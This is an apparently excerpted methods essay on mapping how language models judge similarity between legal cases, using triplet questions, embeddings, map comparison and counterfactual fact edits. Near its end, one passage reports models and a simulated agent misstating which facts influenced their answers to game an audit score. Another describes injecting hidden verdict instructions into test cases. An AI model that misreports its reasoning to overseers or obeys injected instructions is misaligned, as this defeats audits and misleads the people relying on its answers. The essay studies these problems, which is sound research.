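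Experiments by Vankadara and colleagues give a practical multiplier, which the proof does not. With error-free answers, 2 × *d* × *n* × log(*n*) triplets were enough for a good reconstruction. With fewer than a quarter that many, no method did better than random placement on most datasets. If the logarithm is to base 2, thirty cases in three dimensions would need about 880 triplets, and fewer than about 220 would be nearly useless.

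The held-out answers also help the researcher choose the number of dimensions. The researcher can't base this choice on how well the map fits the answers used to draw it, because adding dimensions almost always improves that fit. If maps with one, two, three and four dimensions predict 66%, 76%, 77% and 76% of the held-out answers, two dimensions are probably enough. *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli* adds hypothesis tests to make this judgment more formal.

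The result is the number of dimensions the data can support, which may be lower than the number the model uses. If a fact distinguishes only two of the thirty cases, few random triplets will depend on it, and a map without that fact will predict the model's choices almost as well.

### Maps with named dimensions

The axes of an ordinary map have no meaning of their own, because the researcher can rotate the whole map without changing any distance. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, removed most of this freedom with a method called SPoSE. It gives each item a score of zero or more on every dimension and calculates similarity by multiplying scores:

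similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a*₁ × *b*₁) + (*a*₂ × *b*₂) + …

In an odd-one-out triplet, the probability that a person pairs *a* with *b* is e^(similarity of *a* and *b*) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three possible pairs. The loss function also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of all the scores, which pushes most scores to zero and leaves each item with a short list of properties.

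Zheng and colleagues fitted this model to 1.45 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They started with 90 dimensions, of which 49 remained, and a typical object scored above zero on 14 of those. The map correctly predicted 63.7% of new answers. Guessing would get a third right, and no model could exceed 67.3% because people disagreed with each other. People could name the dimensions, which included food, tools and things made of metal.

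VICE, Muttenthaler and colleagues' successor to SPoSE, also estimates how uncertain each score is and uses that estimate to decide which dimensions to keep. On judgments about 36 foods, it used 5 dimensions where SPoSE used 16, and the two predicted new answers about equally well (69.3% and 69.8%). So more than one map may fit the same judgments well. VICE's dimensions were also more stable, with 87% reappearing when the program started from different random numbers, compared with 63% for SPoSE.

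Both methods would need changes for legal cases. VICE drops any dimension on which five or fewer items have a score reliably above zero. With thirty cases, that rule would remove a legal distinction that mattered in only four. Muttenthaler and colleagues also calculated how many answers would guarantee that a map predicts new triplets nearly as well as the ones it was fitted to. With their suggested settings, thirty cases in three dimensions would need about 7,600 odd-one-out answers, although only 4,060 different questions are possible. The guarantee covers the worst case, so it is too conservative to guide a small study.

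Naming a dimension also takes judgment. If the cases with the highest scores all involve open access, but most of them also involve food companies, the dimension could represent either. A name is a hypothesis that the researcher can test by editing the facts of the cases.

### Checking that a map can exist

A program will draw a map from any set of answers, including random ones, so the researcher needs to check that the answers are compatible with distances. The smallest test uses three cases, A, B and C, each serving once as the reference. The three questions compare distance AB with AC, AB with BC, and AC with BC. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight patterns. Six of these correspond to the six ways of ordering three distances by length. The other two are cycles, which no symmetric distance can produce. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in 25% of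 groups of three.

A lower rate of cycles can still be a bad sign. If a model has a fixed set of distances but gets each answer wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, cycles occur in *p*(1 − *p*) of groups, and two runs of the same question disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If 10% of answers are wrong, 9% of groups are cyclic and 18% of repeated questions get conflicting answers. Cycles should be about half as common as conflicts between runs, and usually less than half, because errors concentrate on close calls. If a model gives conflicting answers to only 4% of repeated questions but produces cycles in 12% of groups, random error is an unlikely explanation. Position bias is a possible cause, so the test should balance the order of the candidates.

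The researcher has to plan these groups, because a random sample of 440 triplets from thirty cases would contain, on average, less than one complete group of three questions. Asking about 100 complete groups would take 300 questions.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a model has an orderly concept structure. Four or more cases can form a loop even if no three do. And if there are no loops at all, a perfect map of thirty cases always exists in 29 dimensions, because that many dimensions can fit any ordering of the distances. Stronger evidence comes from a map with few dimensions that predicts new answers.

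Human judgments don't fit a map perfectly either. According to *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (2016), a collection of 190,376 crowdsourced judgments about pictures of food contains 9,349 pairs of contradictory judgments. Any map must get one judgment in each pair wrong, which is about 5% of the total.

Some departures from a map are systematic. A map has only one distance between two items, but people in Tversky's 1977 experiments judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. A lawyer who compares a new dispute with a famous precedent may likewise give a different answer when the precedent is the reference. If cycles are common, the researcher can check whether they disappear when only new disputes serve as references. Judgments also depend on the other items offered. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato and milk go together when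 the third item is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

### Comparing two maps

A model's map and a lawyer's map can have the same structure even if one is upside down and twice as large. Procrustes alignment removes such differences by shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. The remaining mismatch gives a score:

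*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps after alignment ÷ sum of squared distances of the lawyer's points from their centre)

If the gaps add up to 20 and the lawyer's total is 100, *R*² is 0.80. Some studies report the square root of *R*², the correlation, which makes the fit look better. For example, a correlation of 0.79 corresponds to an *R*² of 0.62.

The alternative, called representational similarity analysis, is to compare the distances directly. Thirty cases have 435 pairs, so each map yields a list of 435 distances, and the researcher calculates the correlation between the two lists. This method works even when the maps have different numbers of dimensions, or when one list comes from ratings instead of a map.

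Both scores should be compared with a chance baseline rather than zero, because Procrustes alignment finds some match between any two maps. With more dimensions, it can match unrelated maps more closely. For two unrelated random maps of thirty cases, *R*² would average roughly 0.07 in three dimensions and more than 0.2 in ten. The researcher can find the baseline for a particular pair of maps by shuffling the case labels on one of them many times and recalculating the score each time.

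A single large division can also inflate both scores. If the model and the lawyer both separate cases with open access from the rest, their maps will match well even if they arrange the cases inside each group quite differently. Comparing the maps within each group would reveal those differences.

### Maps of words and sentences

The best-known comparison of this kind is the 2023 experiment by Suresh and colleagues, which compared feature lists, triplets and ratings for 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Dutch-speaking Belgians provided the human feature lists, while Americans gave the 3,600 triplet answers and rated all 435 pairs. The researchers used the crowd kernel method to draw a three-dimensional map from 90% of the triplet answers. The map correctly predicted 75% of the remaining answers, which is about the rate at which two participants agreed with each other.

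The human maps matched well, with an *R*² of 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. GPT-3's triplet answers were just as orderly as people's, since a map predicted 78% of those held out. But its three maps fitted each other less well. The match between features and triplets was 0.72, where people's was 0.96, and its ratings matched neither of the other two well. Its resemblance to people also depended on the task:

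| GPT-3's task | *R*² with human features | *R*² with human triplets | *R*² with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Ratings from a smaller model, FLAN-T5 XXL, did not even separate the animals from the tools. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more consistent, but none were nearly as consistent as people.

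Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model may have no stable conceptual core that all its answers draw on. But the result for people is less impressive than it looks, because the words fall into two obvious groups. In about 52% of random triplets, one candidate comes from the reference word's group and the other doesn't. If people always chose the candidate from the same group, a map that recorded only each word's group would get all of those triplets right and half of the others by chance, for a total of 76%. So the 75% accuracy is weak evidence that the map captured anything finer, and much of the agreement between the human maps may come from the same division. This makes GPT-3's ratings look worse, since such an obvious division should have been easy to reproduce.

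It is not known whether newer models are more consistent across tasks. No published study appears to have repeated the three-task comparison with current models, and the related evidence is mixed.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared 32 open models with people on 2,539 word triplets, each made up of a reference word and two candidates. They recorded which candidate each model chose when prompted, if it could follow the format, and which candidate's internal numerical representation was closer to the reference word's. In a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters, the internal representations matched the human majority on 80% of triplets but the prompted answers on only 48%, so a small model's answers can understate the distinctions it has learned. In an 8-billion-parameter version, both figures were 82%, the same as for an average person. The gap shrinks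 with size, which suggests that larger models may be more coherent. Agreement with people also varied by kind of relation. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while the internal representations of every model that had only been trained to predict text favoured "rat".

The strongest evidence for a stable core comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama 3 70B a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by examples of other descriptions paired with words, and recorded its internal state as it produced the word. They then compared the distances between concepts under different sets of examples. The pattern of distances after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97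 after 24 examples. So the structure becomes stable once the context makes the task clear. But the task was the same throughout, whereas the inconsistency in GPT-3 appeared when the task changed.

Newer models seem closer to people within a single task. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), people and five models rated 766 words on ten scales. GPT-4, two of its successors and DeepSeek-v3 all matched the human structure better than GPT-3.5 did. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses human judgments to correct models that read images. It applies dimensions derived from behaviour to the models and tests them on odd-one-out questions about photographs.

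A model that matches people's ratings may not match their structure, meaning how far apart the rated items are from one another. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, some of them sarcastic, idiomatic or slang, on 40 questions each. With the more detailed of two prompts, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, but the distances between sentences correlated at only 0.64. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.49. Across three generations of Google's Gemma models, the match in structure rose for sarcasm but fell from 0.70 to 0.31 for emotional sentences.

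Part of that gap probably arises because Bollepally and colleagues averaged the ratings over all the sentences of a type before comparing them, which removes much of the noise, but calculated distances from individual sentences. It is also unclear how well a model could have done, because they put the correlation between two groups of people at 0.95 to 1.00 in their first study and at 0.75 to 0.85 in their second, although both studies describe the same human data. GPT-4 falls well short of the first range but overlaps with the second for some types of sentence.

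The finding most relevant to law comes from Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*. They used 46 round objects, from fruit to sports balls, that vary in kind and size, and drew two-dimensional maps from 2,500 triplets per condition. When the question didn't specify kind or size, the maps of three open models resembled the human map for kind (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79) more than the human map for size (0.50 to 0.57). Telling the models to judge size made their answers much more accurate, but their maps still matched the human size map only modestly (0.34 to 0.63). Altering the models' internal states directly worked less well than instructions.

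Naming the legal issue in a triplet could have a similarly partial effect. A model told to compare precedents on reasonable security measures might pick the bakery precedent and most of the other expected answers, but still arrange the cases differently from lawyers given the same instruction. Accuracy on individual triplets would not show this difference. The researcher should draw a separate map for each issue, because pooling the answers would average several standards into one that neither the model nor a lawyer applies.

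### From words to cases

Unlike a word such as "hammer", which is the same item for everyone, a case in a similarity test is a text of several hundred words, and its writer's style can affect where it lands on the map. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that people judged the similarity of longer texts mainly by meaning, but that form had a separate effect. One precaution is to include two differently worded summaries of each of a few cases. The two versions of a case should land at almost the same point, and the distance between them indicates how much of the map reflects wording.

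Comparisons of long texts can also miss important facts. The same study compared two automatic measures of similarity with people's judgments of meaning. Turning each whole text into a single list of numbers gave a correlation of 0.42, and matching the texts sentence by sentence gave 0.61. The decisive fact in the implant dispute takes up one sentence, and a model that compares the overall content of two summaries may give it little weight.

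Cases probably vary in more ways than tools and reptiles do, so mapping them would take many judgments. Thirty cases in ten dimensions would require about 1,470 triplets by the simplest formula. That is 49 hours of a lawyer's time at two minutes each, and a lawyer who didn't yet know the cases well would probably need longer. Sharing the work among ten lawyers would produce a map of the group that might not describe any of its members. A researcher who wants to compare a model with individual lawyers could use a dozen cases chosen to differ in about three ways. Even if the researcher doubled the formula's result to allow for error, each lawyer would answer only about 260 triplets, in under nine hours. The model could answer all 660 possible triplets many times over.

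A map also can't place a case that wasn't in the original set without new questions to the model, because the program never used the facts of the cases. If the researcher has coded the cases for access, confidentiality agreements, industry and so on, they can skip the map and estimate how much each coded fact contributes to the model's choices. That takes far fewer answers, since there may be five weights to estimate instead of 300 coordinates, and the weights apply to any new case coded the same way. But this method can measure only the effects of facts the researcher coded. If the map and the weights are fitted to the same answers and the map predicts held-out answers clearly better, either the model is using something the researcher didn't code or the weight of one fact depends on another.

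## Changing one fact at a time to see what drives the choice

When two facts tend to occur together, such as open access and a small firm, a map or a set of weights may not show which of them drives a model's choices. To separate them with a targeted edit, the researcher changes who had access, keeps the size of the firm the same, and asks the question again.

### Targeted edits and control edits

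The valve dispute involves a nondisclosure agreement, security measures, and a product that is easy to take apart. The glaze precedent shares the first two factors, and the hinge precedent shares the last two. Suppose a model picks the glaze precedent on nearly every run, whichever precedent comes first. The researcher then deletes the agreement from the valve dispute, leaving it with exactly the same factors as the hinge precedent. A model that chose the glaze precedent because of the agreement should now switch to the hinge precedent.

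The starting answer has to be stable, because a triplet whose answer depends on the order of the candidates may flip no matter what the researcher edits. The edit also has to favour the candidate that the model rejected. If the model had picked the hinge precedent at the start, deleting the agreement would only have strengthened the case for that choice, and the researcher would have learned very little from an unchanged answer.

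Other edits should leave the answer alone. Turning the valve maker into a hinge maker gives the dispute and the hinge precedent the same industry, which has no bearing on whether the owner protected its design. A model that switches after this edit is probably counting surface similarity. Rewording a sentence changes no fact at all, so any flips it causes show how easily the model's answer changes when the text does. That makes it a suitable control edit, and a fact's effect is

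effect = flip rate under the targeted edit − flip rate under the control edit

Suppose a researcher makes all three edits to 100 triplets built like this one:

| Edit to the new dispute | Should the choice change? | Flip rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the nondisclosure agreement | Yes | 40% | 25 points |
| Change the industry to match the rejected precedent | No | 18% | 3 points |
| Reword a sentence | No | 15% | (control) |

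The agreement clearly influences this model's choices, since its effect is 25 points with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 30 triplets instead of 100, the margin would be about 22 points. The industry's effect could easily be zero. But even the agreement's 25 points is a weak response if a competent lawyer would switch on nearly all of these triplets. In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, the same subtraction shows that swapping the legal authority had an effect of 17 to 35 points on human rights verdicts, depending on the model.

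Flip rates depend on how close the comparisons were before the edit. If the log-odds of picking the glaze precedent are 3, the probability of picking it is 95%. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 2 reduces the probability to 73%, so the choice stays the same. The same edit would flip the choice in a triplet whose log-odds started at 1. A researcher who records only flips will therefore conclude that the agreement matters more in a set of close triplets than in a set of easy ones, even if its weight is identical in both. Also recording the average change in log-odds avoids this mistake.

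### Why a flip rate needs a control

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked DeepSeek-R1 questions about 919 descriptions of patients. When they changed the patient's gender, 14.9% of the answers changed. Almost as many, 14.1%, changed when they kept the gender and paraphrased a single sentence. The effect of gender is the difference, 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the paraphrase comparison, a researcher might report that gender decides about one diagnosis in seven.

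Changing a fact in a text also changes its wording, so the flip rate measures the effects of both. Yang and colleagues used controls to re-examine an earlier medical study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, roughly what chance alone would produce at the conventional 5% threshold.

Controls don't remove every effect, since the same method found a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. So if a fact still has an effect after the subtraction, it probably does influence the model.

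The control should be about as large as the targeted edit, because replacing one word changes a text less than rewriting a paragraph. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase each text while changing the same share of its tokens as the targeted edit, normally to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts came that close, they used the closest paraphrase that changed a smaller share. A paraphrase is a poor match for a deletion, though. If the targeted edit removes the sentence about the nondisclosure agreement, a better control would remove a sentence of similar length about something like when the company opened its second factory.

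They also found that measures based on probabilities detected effects far more reliably than flip rates. A flip rate misses a fall in probability from 95% to 85% because the model's choice stays the same. Their test compares the two edits on the same text, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions. The same test for precedents would apply both edits to every triplet and average the differences.

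Yang and colleagues measure only whether a model is sensitive to a fact, not whether it should be. A large effect is a good sign if the fact is legally relevant, such as a nondisclosure agreement, but a bad sign if it is irrelevant, such as the colour of the binder.

### Which changes should matter in law

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, propose a classification for Chinese criminal law:

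| What the edit changes | Examples | Should the legal result change? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and procedural details | The defendant's gender, wealth or education; the level of the court; publicity | No |
| Wording | Paraphrases, reordered descriptions, irrelevant background | No |
| Legal references | A similar statute that does not apply, an invented authority | No |
| Minor facts | Details that decide nothing, equivalent descriptions of the same fact | No |
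| Pressure on the conclusion | Irrelevant expert opinions, emotional language, instructions to reach a verdict | No |
| Elements of the offence | The conduct, the amount of money, the severity of the harm, what caused it | Yes |
| Mental state | Intention instead of negligence, knowledge instead of ignorance | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, voluntary surrender, repeat offending | Yes |
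| Boundaries between statutes | Theft or fraud, robbery or extortion | Yes |

The right-hand column depends on the question. The level of the court doesn't affect whether a defendant is guilty, but it matters to a lawyer looking for a precedent to cite. For a trade-secret test, the facts to edit can come from the catalogue of factors, and the changes that should not matter can be to industry, firm size and wording.

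The researchers built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, about 135 Chinese characters long on average. Each pair contains an original case and an edited version, both labeled with the statutes that apply. The models had to name those statutes, so the experiment did not test similarity. The labels would not carry over to triplets either, where a model chooses which of two precedents is more similar to a new case. Reducing the amount stolen in the new case may change which penalty applies, but if both precedents involve large thefts, both become less similar to the new case and the choice between them can stay the same. A similarity test therefore needs its own expected answers for the edited triplets.

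Chen, Cai and colleagues define two main measures. Invariance is the share of answers that stay the same after an edit that should not matter. Change alignment, as defined in the main text, is the share that change after an edit that should matter. Any change counts, so a model that named statutes at random would score almost perfectly on change alignment. For example, if an edit adds self-defence to an assault case and the model then names the theft statute, its answer counts as aligned.

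The appendix gives a stricter definition, under which the model's answer has to match the updated statutes, and a separate measure counts only exact matches. The published scores for GPT-5.2 are:

| Version of GPT-5.2 | Change alignment | Exactly the right statutes after a material edit | Answers unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.743 | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| With a legal reasoning guide | 0.750 | 70.8% | 4.0% |
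| With worked examples | 0.736 | 73.6% | 7.4% |

GPT-5.2 therefore handled material changes fairly well in short, simple cases, and neither the guide nor the examples helped much. A system that used the same model but checked its proposals with a logic program scored 0.835 on alignment and got 77.0% of the statutes exactly right.

The poor results in the last column come from a much harsher test than a change of industry. The researchers appended hostile text to the cases, such as a fabricated authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. The two collections they attacked average about five applicable statutes per case, so adding or dropping one could count as a changed answer. Judging from their other figures, the direct version had exactly the right statutes in only about 2% of these cases before the attack, so many of the changes were from one wrong list to another. When Sadhu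 and colleagues hid instructions in human rights cases telling the model to find a violation, only 18.5% to 41.4% of the verdicts changed, partly because many were already findings of a violation. Neither experiment shows how well a model ignores an ordinary irrelevant fact.

Other studies have used smaller edits and stricter scoring. *AFL-Law* uses 100 Indian Supreme Court cases to test whether verdicts stay the same despite irrelevant signs of authority, persuasive framing and translation. For *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the grade of an injury. *JPO* counts a response as consistent only if the model's article, charge or sentence moves in the legally expected direction.

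The direction of a flip matters in triplets too, even though the model can only switch to the other candidate. Suppose a model picks the hinge precedent for the valve dispute, then switches to the glaze precedent after the researcher deletes the agreement. The deletion removed something the dispute shared with the glaze precedent, so the model switched in the wrong direction. If the researcher counted all flips together, this one would count as evidence that the model understands the agreement's importance. It is better to count flips in each direction separately and to expect few in the wrong direction.

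### Comparing stated and measured importance

Once a researcher has measured a fact's effect on a model's answer, they can compare it with what the model wrote about that fact. According to Sadhu and colleagues, Jambula's *FACET* (2026) does this for US tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It changes facts in tort cases and checks whether models change which factors they credit for their answers. The models did so for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones.

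If "canonical" means prominent in standard accounts of the law, a model may be citing the textbook factors whatever the facts are. Citing security measures in a trade-secret case would then be weak evidence of what drove its choice, because any textbook would mention them. A less obvious reason, such as how many outsiders had seen the design, might be more informative.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, put numbers on the comparison. A model answers a question and reports how much each part of the input influenced it, from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace one part at a time, and the share of replacements that change the answer is that part's measured importance. The score is

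score = 1 − average of (stated importance − measured importance)²

In one example, a manager filling a job that requires punctuality is choosing between a punctual candidate and a more experienced one who arrives late. The model picks the punctual candidate.

| Part of the question | Stated importance | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|
| Race, gender and age | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 |
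| Years of experience | 0.0 | 0 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 |

The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49, 0.01, 0 and 0.49. Their average is 0.20, so the score is 0.80.

A model that reported 0.5 for everything would never be more than 0.5 away from the truth and so would always score at least 0.75, which makes a score of 0.80 less impressive than it sounds. Five models averaged 0.965 on arithmetic problems, 0.783 on questions about several documents, 0.709 on questions involving social stereotypes and 0.458 on questions that require unstated steps of reasoning. On the last two, the models' reports were less accurate than a uniform 0.5 would have been. None of the questions concerned law. The formula also does not subtract a control, so some of the measured importance may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

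The paper mainly concerns which facts to check when there are too many to check them all. If the model's reports are scored, concentrating on the facts it called important gives it an incentive to leave out influential ones, since a fact reported as unimportant is unlikely to be checked. A simulated agent that maximised its score falsely reported 36.9% of the facts as having no influence. Reserving a tenth of the checks for facts chosen independently of the report brought truthful reporting to about 98%. Real models followed the incentive strongly when the prompt stated the payoff of each report, and much less when they had to work it out.

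An ordinary similarity test doesn't score the model's explanation, so deliberate omissions are a minor worry unless developers train a model on such scores. Editing only the facts mentioned in the explanation has a simpler fault that applies to any model. If the explanation mentions only open access and the researcher edits only that fact, the test will miss any preference for matching industries. The researcher should therefore choose at least some of the facts to edit before reading the explanation.

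### Edits that change more than they should

Some facts are hard to change alone. A researcher can delete the fact that the defendant took the product apart (F25 in the catalogue that Zhang and Ashley use) and keep the fact that the product's secret can be learned that way (F16). But making the product impossible to take apart removes both facts, so if the model's choice changed, the researcher could not tell which one mattered.

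The published example from Chen, Cai and colleagues has this problem. The edit to a bribery case adds an intermediary, a benefit sought in return for the bribe, and the suspect's voluntary surrender, but only the surrender accounts for the expected change in the statutes. If a model changed its answer, this pair wouldn't show whether it had responded to the surrender or the intermediary. Combining edits may also explain why their breakdown by type of edit lists 55% of the "noise" edits and 42% of the "expression" edits as changed. If "changed" refers to the legal labels, as it appears to, many supposedly harmless edits were combined with material ones.

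An edit can also produce a case that no court would see, and a model may react to the strangeness instead of the law. If the case is famous, the model may ignore the edit. For example, if a researcher makes the ginger beer bottle in *Donoghue v Stevenson* clear, a model that knows the original may answer as if the bottle were still opaque.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, give the most thorough procedure for avoiding these faults. They edited real Chinese criminal cases, changing one decisive condition so that the charge no longer held. An edit might add that the defendant was resisting an attack. Their eleven checks adapt easily to a trade-secret edit, and the table applies them to one meant to restrict the implant company's shared drive to four people.

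| Check | An edit that fails it |
|---|---|
| The other material facts stay the same | The chemist no longer joins a competitor |
| The edit makes the intended change | The company encrypts its backups, but every employee can still open the drive |
| The change is large enough to have the intended legal effect | Everyone except two interns can open the drive |
| The change covers every relevant act | The formula also hangs on a noticeboard in the canteen |
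| The timing fits | The company restricts the drive after the chemist has left |
| The text does not contradict itself | A later sentence still says that every employee could open the drive |
| The edit respects the fixed facts of the original | The company has three employees, but four of them have access |
| The new facts are plausible | Armed guards watch the drive day and night |
| The edit adds no second legal ground | The chemist also signs a nondisclosure agreement |
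| The text does not hint at the conclusion | The narrator calls the precautions reasonable |
| The edit reads naturally | Every edited case ends with the same stock sentence about passwords |

A language model wrote the edits for PROSE and screened them. Two master's students in criminal law then independently judged each of the 12,564 pairs that passed this screening, and a law professor settled the 1,492 pairs (12%) on which they disagreed. This review rejected 1,086 pairs and left 11,478.

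The two students agreed on 88% of pairs, but both accepted most pairs, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The published counts imply a Cohen's kappa of little more than 0.5 at best. Trained reviewers often disagreed about which edits were sound, even though whether one changed fact defeats a criminal charge is a fairly definite question. They would probably disagree more about whether an edit should make one precedent closer than another.

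Wang and colleagues started with 20,055 cases and screened out 43% of them, mostly before the human review. The remaining cases are likely to be those in which one fact can be changed cleanly, so a model may do better on them than it would on complicated disputes.

The simplest way to establish how an edit affects legal similarity is to give several lawyers the edited triplet without telling them what changed. If nearly all switch to the hinge precedent when the agreement is removed, the researcher can score a model that doesn't switch as wrong. If the lawyers split, the triplet can still show how much weight the model gives the agreement, but not whether the model is right.

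### Facts that matter in combination

Editing one fact at a time can miss a fact that has a substitute. Suppose a researcher compares a version of the valve dispute with the glaze precedent, whose owner protected its secret, and the bakery precedent, whose owner did not. The valve maker has both a nondisclosure agreement and a locked room. The researcher writes four versions of the dispute and records the log-odds that the model picks the glaze precedent, with the probability in brackets:

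| | Locked room | No locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2.0 (88%) | 1.8 (86%) |
| No agreement | 1.7 (85%) | −1.5 (18%) |

Deleting the agreement from the original lowers the log-odds by only 0.3, and deleting the locked room by only 0.2. Neither edit flips the choice, but deleting both facts lowers the log-odds by 3.5 and flips it. The model's choice seems to depend on whether the owner took any precaution at all, and either fact is enough. Deleting only one fact at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither matters.

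The two-by-two design reveals this because it measures the agreement's effect twice, once with the locked room and once without it. The first effect is 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3, and the second is 1.8 − (−1.5) = 3.3. The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = both facts − agreement only − locked room only + neither fact

Here it is 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.7 − 1.5 = −3.0. A negative value means the facts can substitute for each other. A value near zero means each fact has its own weight, as a simple distance model assumes. A positive value means each fact depends on the other for its effect, as in the hiring example, where lateness should count heavily only if the job requires punctuality. In that case, deleting either fact removes the whole effect, so single edits will attribute all of it to each fact.

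Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the same calculation to larger groups of facts in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* They took ten phrases from each criminal or human rights case, hid them in every possible combination (2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a case), and recorded how the model's score for its verdict changed. Legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases bore on the verdict, and the researchers calculated how much of the total effect came from legitimate combinations.

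In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a small legal model, correctly predicted a verdict of assault for Andy. But the phrase "with a shovel" raised its score for that verdict by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both describe what Bob did. These effects nearly cancelled out, so neither was visible in the verdict. Only 41.5% of the total effect came from combinations of phrases that annotators considered legitimate. Across the four models tested, over half of the combinations were unreasonable or incorrect by this standard.

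These results probably overstate the problem for current models. All four models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also hid phrases by altering the model's internal representation of them, which leaves a gap where a coherent case would have a different fact. And when a legitimate phrase had a joint effect with one about Bob, they usually counted all of that effect as illegitimate. Another of their examples avoids the gap by replacing a phrase with an ordinary alternative. When they changed a robbery victim's occupation from judge to volunteer, SaulLM's answer changed from robbery to "not mentioned". Attributing this change to the occupation would require a control edit.

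Testing every combination is rarely practical with a closed model. For ten facts, measuring each fact and each pair takes 56 versions of a case: the original, ten with one fact changed, and 45 with two. At 20 runs in each order, one triplet needs 2,240 runs, before any control edits. Testing only the pairs that the law connects takes fewer runs. A nondisclosure agreement and a locked room bear on the same legal concern, so they are natural substitutes. An interaction between the agreement and the ease of taking a valve apart would be more surprising.

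## What similarity orderings cannot settle

Even if a model answers every possible triplet question about thirty cases without contradicting itself, several accounts of its legal concepts can still fit all 12,180 answers. This is called underdetermination. Well-chosen new cases remove much of the doubt about distances on the map and about facts that occur together, but they help less in identifying which concept underlies the answers.

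### How far a map can stretch

In a hypothetical example, three owners guarded a recipe with different degrees of care. A kept it in a safe that nobody else could open, B gave it to four people, and C gave it to every employee. Suppose a model compares the cases only by how widely the owner shared the recipe, and a map places them at 0, 1 and 3 on a line.

When A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, B is closer to A than C is (1 against 3), A is closer to B than C is (1 against 2), and B is closer to C than A is (2 against 3). If C moves to 10, the distances become 1 and 10 from A, 1 and 9 from B, and 9 and 10 from C, so all three answers stay the same. But B now lies a tenth of the way from A to C instead of a third, so A and B nearly coincide. The answers therefore can't show whether the model treats sharing with four people as a real loss of secrecy or as almost none.

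Shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling a map is harmless because the distances stay in proportion. Stretching changes the proportions and affects the scores researchers use to compare maps. Procrustes alignment gives the two maps above an *R*² of 0.94, although they agree on every answer. With other positions for B, *R*² can fall almost to 0.75. A model's map can therefore fit a lawyer's map imperfectly even if the model and the lawyer agree on every triplet.

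Adding cases leaves less room to stretch the map. Suppose owner D gave the recipe to one department, and the model's answers put B closer to D than to A, and D closer to C than to A. If A is at 0 and B at 1, the first answer puts D below 2. The second puts C at less than twice D's position, so C must be below 4, which rules out the map with C at 10.

Mathematicians have shown that this tightening continues. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) traces the argument to the psychologist Roger Shepard. In 1966 he argued that if infinitely many items fill a whole space, the ordering fixes everything except position, orientation and scale. He tacitly assumed that any rival map would fill the whole space too. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved that the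 ordering approximately fixes a large finite set of items if the researcher can compare the distance between any two with the distance between any other two. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) extended the result to triplets.

His proof for two or more dimensions starts from the fact that when items fill a region, the answers determine which of them are equally far from a given item. A triangle that is equilateral on one map must therefore be equilateral on any other map that fits the answers. This means a point midway between two others stays midway, so the map cannot be stretched unevenly.

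These results assume that the items are points in a space with a known, small number of dimensions, that the researcher has every answer and all of them are correct, and that the items fill a region ever more densely. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, show what can happen when there is a gap between groups of items. They place half the items on a line within 0.1 of position 0 and the other half within 0.1 of position 1. Moving the second group 1,000 units away changes none of the triplet answers. Arias-Castro and colleagues later dropped the requirement that the items fill a single connected region, but their proof needs at least two dimensions, where items in one group can help locate items in the other from several angles.

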